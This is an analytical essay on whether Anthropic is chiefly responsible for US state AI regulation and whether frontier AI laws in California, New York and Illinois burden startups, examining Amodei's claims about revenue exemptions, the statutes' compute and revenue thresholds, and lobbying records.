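Amodei did not address the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation either. He came closest when he said that many other organisations had also opposed the moratorium. Sacks had offered no evidence for this claim, so Amodei had little to rebut, but he could have mentioned that SB 53 had passed the state senate unanimously before Anthropic endorsed it, or that Clark had criticised New York's bill. In response to Sacks's last claim, that state regulation was damaging startups, Amodei defended one law and did not discuss the others.

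The people in the industry who took sides that week didn't fill these gaps. Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic. Nolan reports that he called the company "one of the good guys" and grouped it with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies trying to deploy AI safely. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman with one word, "Indeed". Their exchange was about which companies were trustworthy, and neither man discussed what any law would cost a startup. Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, had less at stake. He judged, from years of weighing corporate claims, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking" their concern, and he noted that the accusation was convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors.

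### The essay of January 2026

Amodei next wrote about small companies in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of very powerful AI that was not a rebuttal of Sacks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates it to 26 January. Amodei wrote that, as a general rule, government action should be as simple as possible, avoid collateral damage and impose "the least burden necessary to get the job done". He accepted that regulation often backfires. He had learned from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy how easy it is to draw lines that look important in advance and silly afterwards.

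He applied this rule to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He wrote that in "supporting and helping to craft these laws", Anthropic had tried to limit the damage, for example by exempting smaller companies that were unlikely to produce frontier models. He added in a footnote that the two laws "do not apply at all" to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. For SB 53, this is a stronger version of the overstatement he made in October.

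Amodei wanted to exempt small companies because they are unlikely to build dangerous models, and Anthropic had given much the same reason when it endorsed SB 53. That reason would not apply to a small company that did build a frontier model. A startup that found a much cheaper way to train one would threaten Anthropic's business and, by Amodei's reasoning, would also be a proper subject for regulation.

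Sacks can also cite the phrase "helping to craft", which goes further than Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and proposed an early exemption. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei went further still and wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, an Illinois bill. Anthropic may have helped with all three laws without being the main cause of any of them, and companies tend to overstate their own influence. Still, after these two essays Anthropic cannot easily claim that it played no active part in the legislation.

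Frazier (2026) replied to the January essay the same day in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. He directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and is wary of state AI laws. He agreed with most of Amodei's principles, but on the exemptions he wrote that startups "contest the idea that these revenue carveouts free them from higher compliance burdens". He concluded that policymakers should look less at the text of any one bill and more at what AI companies experience.

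Frazier named no startup and gave no figure, so this report is not yet evidence that the complaint is true. It is plausible in principle, because an exempt company may still pay a lawyer to confirm its exemption, and a large customer may ask it for the safety documents that the law requires from bigger suppliers. Frazier also pointed to bills in Utah and Washington that would make companies selling AI companions remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Amodei's defence rests on exemptions in frontier laws, so it does not cover bills like these, which regulate a product regardless of who trained the model inside it.

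### The post of August 2026

Amodei's third answer came after Gavin Baker, who runs investments at Atreides Management, repeated a rumour about him on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026. Baker said several people he trusted had told him of a remark by Amodei that Anthropic could one day be "the only private company in the world". Kahn reports that Baker took this as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, called it "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

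Anthropic denied the story. Sasha de Marigny, its communications chief, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, another employee, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. Baker thanked Douglas for correcting the record, but said that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and found it believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging. Sacks later pointed out, correctly, that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the alleged remark. But an anonymous, second-hand quotation that the company denies and Baker stopped defending is very weak evidence about Anthropic's plans.

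Amodei replied to Baker on 15 August. He rejected the idea that the only options are regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and wide distribution without regulation. He wrote that Silicon Valley treats regulation as a synonym for regulatory capture, but that a rule's effect depends on its contents. He argued that fair institutions can also spread power, and compared them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

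Then came the claim that bears most directly on startups. Anthropic tries very hard, Amodei wrote, to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while \*advantaging\* smaller competitors". He gave four examples:

- SB 53, which he described as completely exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue.
- SB 1047, which had a lower threshold that Anthropic "objected to".
- The government testing that Anthropic had advocated, with more rigorous tests for frontier models than for weaker ones.
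- *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which AI company employees asked for ways to slow automated AI development. In Anthropic's preferred version, a slowdown would bind the best models and leave alone the developers catching up.

Amodei's account of SB 1047 is imprecise. The bill set its threshold by training cost, not revenue, and the minimum threshold Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter applied to companies that adapt another developer's model.

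SB 53 is a poor example for a different reason. Amodei can fairly say that it spares startups, but he has little basis for saying that it favours them. An exemption saves a small company the cost of complying, but it gives that company an advantage over Anthropic only if the law costs Anthropic something. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law can hardly have slowed it down or helped anyone catch up.

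Stricter tests and a slower pace for the best models would burden Anthropic much more, and they fit his description better. Making the leaders wait would give everyone behind them time to catch up. But it would do much less to help a challenger overtake Anthropic, because a challenger that reached the frontier would face the same tests and pacing just as it was becoming a serious rival. It would probably also find a delay harder to survive than Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

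Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power whether or not governments regulate it. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, explains that Amodei was relying on scaling laws, the observation that models improve as developers use more resources to build them. He thinks open-weight models reduce this concentration only a little, since whoever has the most chips still has the advantage. If he is right, cost is the main reason so few companies compete at the frontier, and Anthropic has less need for regulation to keep startups out. But when a market has so few challengers, a rule that discourages one of them also does more harm.

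In the second half of his post, Amodei addressed the accusation of fear-mongering. He denied that he had been too negative, saying that his essays covered benefits as well as risks but that people picked out the gloomy parts for social media clips. He called the public's dislike of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that advertising would not cure. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. This answers Baker, who blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. But Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation, and to answer that charge Amodei would have had to show that his warnings were proportionate to the evidence. Ma notes that Amodei had recently toned down one of his best-known warnings, about the loss of white-collar jobs, as Anthropic prepared to go public.

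### Sacks's retort

Sacks complained about queues at a "DMV for AI". He also wrote on X that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". He was objecting to delay and central control. In the remarks Kahn quotes, he did not address the thresholds on which Amodei had based his case.

Sacks was more specific about one of Amodei's ideas on the podcast of 21 August. Amodei had supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Shortform's summary, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks argued that such a body would call itself self-regulation but act as a government agency, requiring approval before release and protecting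 established companies from competition. This is a better argument than the one about queues, because an industry body would probably depend on the largest companies for expertise and could come to share their outlook. Its strength depends on whether the body would examine small developers at all.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article on Sacks's side, argued that rules made for a company of Anthropic's size are "barriers to entry" for a ten-person startup. That would be true if the startup had to follow them, but SB 53's stricter duties do not apply to a company that small.

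Kahn took Amodei's side and compared AI companies to restaurants. He granted that big chains probably find health and labour rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, and that they have more lobbying power. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. The comparison fits application startups, which are numerous and can enter the market cheaply, better than it fits frontier developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a rule that deterred even one newcomer could noticeably reduce competition.

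## Which companies do the state laws cover?

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on companies that train very large AI models, and all three use the same two thresholds. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP has a few basic duties, even if it is a startup with little revenue. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it has many more duties and risks fines. A startup that only builds products on other companies' models has no duties under any of the three laws.

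### How SB 53 defines a frontier developer

In AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each definition builds on the one before. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing power on it.

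A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of its affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

Later training counts towards the compute threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting training into stages. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's first training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

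Revenue matters under SB 53 only if a company is a frontier developer, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if it has never tried to train a model of this size. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article stated that no current model reached the compute threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate. Anthropic treats itself as covered.

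### What the law requires

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
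- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith;
- allow employees who work on these risks to report serious dangers or violations without retaliation, and tell them that they have this right.

A large frontier developer must also:

- publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors;
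- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- run an anonymous channel through which employees can report dangers, with monthly updates to the person who reported.

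"Catastrophic risk" here has the narrow meaning of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, so most small developers would probably never file a report. A small laboratory whose model is stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. An incident that causes no actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

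Only large frontier developers can be fined under the law. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking it.

A smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no penalty. It faces more legal risk over whistleblowing, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put those protections in the Labor Code, apart from the section on fines. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the burden of proof shifts to the developer once the employee has made an initial case. The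 law gives nobody a right to sue over its other duties.

California's general unfair competition law might fill that gap. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how people could use it to enforce AB 2013, a separate California law on disclosing training data, and puts the civil penalties at up to $2,500 per violation. It is uncertain whether a court would apply the unfair competition law to SB 53's lighter duties.

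### Does SB 53 exempt every company below $500 million?

Amodei has claimed three times, first in October 2025, that SB 53 exempts every company below $500 million in revenue. But under the statute, a frontier developer with no revenue still has to publish transparency reports, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers. Legislators intended this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) said that developers who met only the compute threshold would have to publish "a high-level transparency report". That analysis is dated 11 September 2025, nearly six weeks before Amodei's first statement.

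Still, the error makes little difference to the cost of complying with the law. The short transparency report mostly contains facts that a company would normally publish anyway, since customers need to know what languages a model supports and how they may use it. The company can put these facts in the model card, the technical document that developers usually release with a model. The whistleblower rules are a more serious commitment, but they mostly forbid things a well-run company has no need to do.

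Few startups are in this position. The 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing alone would cost about $140 million. The price and the efficiency are assumptions, but a company with the money for a run of this size can also pay for the work of writing a short report.

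Amodei's claim would have been accurate if he had said that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million from the safety framework and from fines. That would have supported his argument almost as well. A founder planning a very large training run would misunderstand the law if they relied on what he did say.

### New York and Illinois

Hochul thought New York's original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendments that align the act with SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

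The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer almost word for word. It therefore has the same lower tier, so Amodei's claim of a full exemption under the RAISE Act is also wrong. A small frontier developer must publish the same short transparency report, but has only 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.

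New York also requires large frontier developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law has the same two tiers and a 72-hour deadline, and its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's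 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for stricter duties | More than $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
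| Duties below the revenue threshold | Short transparency report, incident reports, honest statements on risk, whistleblower protection | Same, without the whistleblower rules | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
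| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The registration rules in New York and Illinois contain some loose drafting. Both states apply a daily penalty to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing, and neither law defines "large frontier model". But only large frontier developers have to file, so a startup that runs someone else's model should not face the penalty.

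These laws are so similar that Sacks's complaint about a patchwork has limited force. A company needs to work out only once whether it is covered, and a single report on its website can satisfy all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. California and Illinois also bar their cities from adding their own rules on frontier models. Each state can accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system, although Illinois will do so only if it includes audits. A developer would still have to report a serious incident to a different office in each state, and a large developer would have to register twice.

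### Four companies under SB 53

A startup that sells a contract-drafting tool and pays Anthropic each time the tool calls Claude has no duties under SB 53. It has not trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer, even if its revenue reaches $600 million. Selling access to a product that contains a frontier model does not trigger the law's release duties either, because those apply only to frontier developers.

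When a startup downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own data), the computing power used in the original training run counts toward the adapted model's total. The adapted model is therefore a frontier model if the original developer used more than 10^26 FLOP. But the startup is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and fine-tuning rarely takes close to that amount. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would therefore take about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

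On a strict reading, the rule for counting computation arguably counts the original training run toward the startup's total. The Assembly committee's analysis suggests otherwise, describing a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary level of computing power. The statute's findings also mention the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Even on the strict reading, a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties and would not face fines.

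Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which Governor Hochul accepted that when an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the original developer may explain in its incident report the limits of what it knows. Hochul assumed that the original developer files the report.

A laboratory that trains above the threshold but has almost no revenue is a frontier developer with the lighter duties. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so the laboratory could raise $2 billion and spend most of it on training without becoming a large frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started a training run and intends to pass 10^26 FLOP, so its duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, begin before it has a finished model.

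If that laboratory then earned $600 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It would need a published framework in California from that day, because SB 53 has no grace period. In Illinois, the audit duty would begin 90 days later. A fast-growing startup would be wise to write its framework before it has to, so the laws may create some work for companies still below the revenue threshold.

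A small laboratory that has trained a frontier model becomes a large frontier developer if a large company buys it, because the buyer's revenue then counts along with its own. The statute does not specify whether this happens on the day of the purchase or at the start of the next calendar year. The more natural reading is that it happens at once, since the laboratory and its new parent together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If the laboratory has trained only small models, the purchase does not make it a frontier developer.

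The affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding the stricter duties by moving its training into a small subsidiary. It can also apply to a young company that is nominally separate from a larger one. For example, a laboratory with $20 million in revenue would count as large if its controlling investor also controlled a retailer with $1 billion in revenue. A minority investment should not make a laboratory count as large, but SB 53 does not define control, so a laboratory with one dominant investor would need legal advice.

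### Who has published a framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, its designated compliance document for SB 53, shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

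Many other developers had safety policies, but having one does not show that a company has complied with SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most of these policies grew out of voluntary commitments, including several that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The list includes startups such as Magic, so some small companies wrote a policy before any law required one.

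Even large developers have a good deal of freedom under SB 53, partly because they can loosen their frameworks after publishing them. They must justify a material change but do not have to keep the old text online. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks, most of them voluntary, and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Anthropic's SB 53 framework had gone through four versions by July 2026, and the company had withdrawn the first three from its site, so readers could not check its list of changes.

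### Contracts and future thresholds

These laws may still affect companies they don't cover. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) expected that the original RAISE Act would not directly regulate most New York businesses but might affect them when customers and suppliers checked each other's risks. For example, a large developer with 72 hours to report an incident might require startups that use its model to tell it about serious problems within a day, and a startup has little power to negotiate such terms.

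The laws give developers only a weak reason to do this. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to believe that an incident has happened, so a customer's failure to report an incident does not make the developer miss the deadline. The laws also do not require developers to pass any duty on to customers. Startups may even benefit, because a hospital that asks a small supplier about the model inside its product can now read the developer's published framework and risk summaries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly argues that companies that build on these models can use such documents to understand the risks they may inherit.

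A more serious concern for startups is that legislators could lower the thresholds. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It might recommend an update because, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, a dangerous model may take less computation as training becomes more efficient. The department may propose tests based on a model's abilities.

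The department can only recommend changes, however, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. They also raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which favours startups. Calls for a lower compute threshold are now part of the argument over federal law.

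New York's office has more freedom. It cannot change the thresholds, which are in the statute, but it can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, and the act does not limit these to large developers. A small frontier developer could therefore have to disclose more without new legislation.

More companies will also cross the compute threshold if it stays the same, because computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $35 million after four years, and many more startups could afford it. They would have only the lighter duties until their revenue passed $500 million.

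## Is Anthropic chiefly responsible for state AI regulation?

Anthropic is probably not chiefly responsible for state AI regulation. Only two of the 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025 concerned the safety of frontier models, the subject Anthropic campaigned on, and Anthropic had fully endorsed just one of them. Anthropic influenced the content of SB 53 and probably made the bill easier for Newsom to sign. But the company has no visible connection to Colorado's AI Act, which Sacks said was probably the most excessive state law.

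Anthropic is "principally responsible" only if most of the state laws that burden startups are of a kind it supported and would have failed without its support.

### What states legislate about

MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for businesses, counted 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, up from 634 the year before (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, quotes Sacks citing a similar figure, 1,200 bills, as proof that fifty states were going in fifty directions.

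Most of those bills failed, and most of the laws that passed put no duties on AI companies. Of the 144 new laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Another 22 applied only to public bodies, and 27 required nothing of anyone. The other 28 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Two of these, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are about frontier safety. They make up about 1 per cent of the year's AI laws and 7 per cent of those that bind businesses.

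The other business laws are mostly narrow. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists the 26 that states had passed by November. One requires Texas doctors to check AI output before they enter it in a patient's record. Another requires food delivery platforms in California to let customers reach a person.

Bills that failed can also worry startups, so the table below shows each subject's share of proposed bills next to the number of laws enacted. The shares come from *The State of State AI* by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), who sorted 210 bills relevant to industry by subject, sometimes giving a bill more than one label. The 2025 laws come from MultiState's lists. The 2026 laws come from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at New York University.

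| Subject | Share of labels on 2025 bills | Laws enacted in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2026, by 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | No separate figure | 67 | No separate figure |
| Chatbots, including companions used by children | 3.8% | 5 | 14 |
| Health care | 8.8% | 9 | At least 6, on health insurers |
| Hiring and other high-risk decisions | 21.3% | None as broad as Colorado's | Colorado's narrower replacement |
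| Frontier models | 2.9% | 2 | Whistleblower rules in Connecticut |

Gluck and colleagues also use a broader "AI safety" label, which covers safety testing and whistleblowers. Including bills with that label raises the frontier share to at most 8.3 per cent. Bills on hiring and other high-risk decisions were more than twice as common.

The number of bills grew again in 2026. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, which lobbies for startups, reports more than 1,500 in 45 states. But Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. His definition is wider than MultiState's and gives 159 laws for all of 2025. Illinois added its frontier law a few days after 1 July, and California passed two more in the autumn.

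Chatbots were the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026. Hayden links the demand for these laws to lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Brennen found that eight of the states that passed chatbot laws were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. By Engine's account, the harshest law is in Tennessee, a Republican state, which made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do such things as provide emotional support. Anthropic's transparency proposal contains nothing close to this, and the Tennessee law doesn't fit Sacks's description of state regulation as a project of the Left.

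Counting laws can mislead, because one law in California can matter more than dozens elsewhere. Engine argues that frontier laws still affect startups that build on the largest models, even though the duties fall on the models' developers. If those indirect effects were large, the two frontier laws would deserve more weight than a simple count gives them. But Engine does not measure the effects, and its main complaint is that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Most of those obligations come from laws on particular uses of AI, such as chatbots and health care.

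### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law, enacted in May 2024, is a good test of Sacks's claim because it covered ordinary businesses. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it applied to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Developers of these systems and businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses using them also had to write impact assessments. An application startup that sold software for ranking job applicants would have had duties under this law, and so would many of its customers.

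Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* reports that Sacks used the law as his example of "unnecessary" state regulation. He objected that the law could make an AI model illegal because its results affected different groups unequally.

FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the bill's lobbying register, which lists neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Google and Microsoft registered to seek amendments, and Meta and Amazon had some lobbyists seeking amendments and others monitoring the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while Consumer Reports supported it. Anthropic could still have influenced the bill without registering, for example through a trade association, but it was a much smaller company in early 2024, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. It doesn't seem to have taken a public position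 on the later rewrites either.

Startups and their investors had more influence on what happened next. A lawyer quoted by PYMNTS recalled that critics at first thought the bill too friendly to business, and that startups and venture capitalists attacked it almost as soon as it passed. Governor Jared Polis set up a task force to improve it. Legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the law to 30 June 2026. Then Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court, the Justice Department joined the case, and the court paused enforcement.

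On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes. Businesses will have to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, starting in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays the law. The new law drops the duties of care and the impact assessments. It is stricter in one respect, because it has no exemption for small businesses that use AI, as Alston & Bird notes.

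Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, and other states did not copy it. MultiState counted about a dozen bills in 2025 with broad duties for businesses that use AI, and none of those modelled on Colorado's became law. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

### Who caused SB 53?

SB 53 is the strongest example for Sacks, since Anthropic endorsed it and Amodei later wrote of "helping to craft" it. Two of its main features also match what Anthropic requested in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047: large developers decide what their published safety protocols contain, and they have 15 days to report an incident.

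Others had at least as much to do with state AI regulation as Anthropic did. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Anthropic had supported any California bill. After the veto he introduced another bill, this time following the findings of Newsom's expert group. Advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to develop it and campaigning for it.

The timing is weaker evidence about Anthropic's role than it may seem. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 months before Anthropic endorsed it, but that version was mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties on 9 July 2025, after the expert group's final report in June and two days after Anthropic published its own transparency proposal. Two days is too short for the proposal to have been the source of the text, but Anthropic may well have been talking to Wiener's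 office before then. The unanimous vote therefore shows that the Senate was willing to pass an AI bill from Wiener, but not that the transparency duties would have passed without Anthropic.

Companies other than Anthropic were also involved in the final text. A Politico article linked by KQED described Wiener's September amendments as having "apparent input from OpenAI, others". Gizmodo reported that after Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased and Meta called it a step in the right direction.

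The endorsement probably mattered most to Newsom. He had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and large business and technology groups were asking him to reject this one too. Amodei helped him answer any objection that the duties were unworkable by telling KQED that Anthropic already did this kind of testing while growing fast, so other large companies could too. Still, Newsom had chosen the experts whose advice the bill followed, so he had his own reason to sign. SB 53 would more likely than not have become law without Anthropic, which may have done more to soften its duties than to get it passed.

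New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without Anthropic's support and despite Clark's criticism, so a frontier AI bill could pass a large state's legislature without the company's help. There is a stronger case that Anthropic made a difference in Illinois, where Amodei says it helped pass SB 315, but OpenAI also endorsed that bill. Engine reports that OpenAI described such laws as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

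### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first, according to figures from Politico that Gizmodo cites. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Anthropic's quarterly spending passed $1 million for the first time in the third quarter, which ended two weeks before Sacks's post. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, spent $1.3 million in that quarter. Meta spent $5.8 million, according to TipRanks' *Meta tops tech lobbying spending in Q3, Axios reports*.

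Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* puts their second-quarter spending at $1.97 million and $1.2 million. Meta was still far ahead of both, spending $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

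These sums cover only federal lobbying, so they are weak evidence about state laws. Companies report what they spend on lobbying in California or New York to those states. The subjects Axios listed for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 included chip exports, data centres and Trump's AI action plan. Federal lobbying could have affected the states through the moratorium, and Anthropic's spending jumped in the quarter that ended the day before the Senate voted on it. The total does not show how much of the money was spent on lobbying about the moratorium.

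Much larger sums went into elections. By October 2025, Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the PACs would promote pro-AI messages before the 2026 midterms. The best known, Leading the Future, has backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

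In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation makes Anthropic an important funder of the campaign for regulation, but it could have influenced only what states did later, because Newsom and Hochul had already signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### The best case for Sacks

Sacks could accept all of these counts and still argue that Anthropic made state regulation possible. If Congress had adopted the moratorium, states could have enforced few of the laws described here. By this argument, anyone who helped defeat it shares responsibility for the chatbot and health laws too, whether or not they wanted them. Amodei was the most prominent head of an AI company to oppose the moratorium, and legislators could quote him against the claim that the industry needed protection from the states.

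This is a better argument than one about particular bills, but it would also make many Republican governors and most state attorneys general responsible, since they opposed the moratorium too. Despite the final 99–1 vote, Cruz had come close to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, whose main worry was child safety. To show that Anthropic was chiefly responsible, Sacks would need evidence that it changed Blackburn's mind, or the minds of several other senators, and he has offered none.

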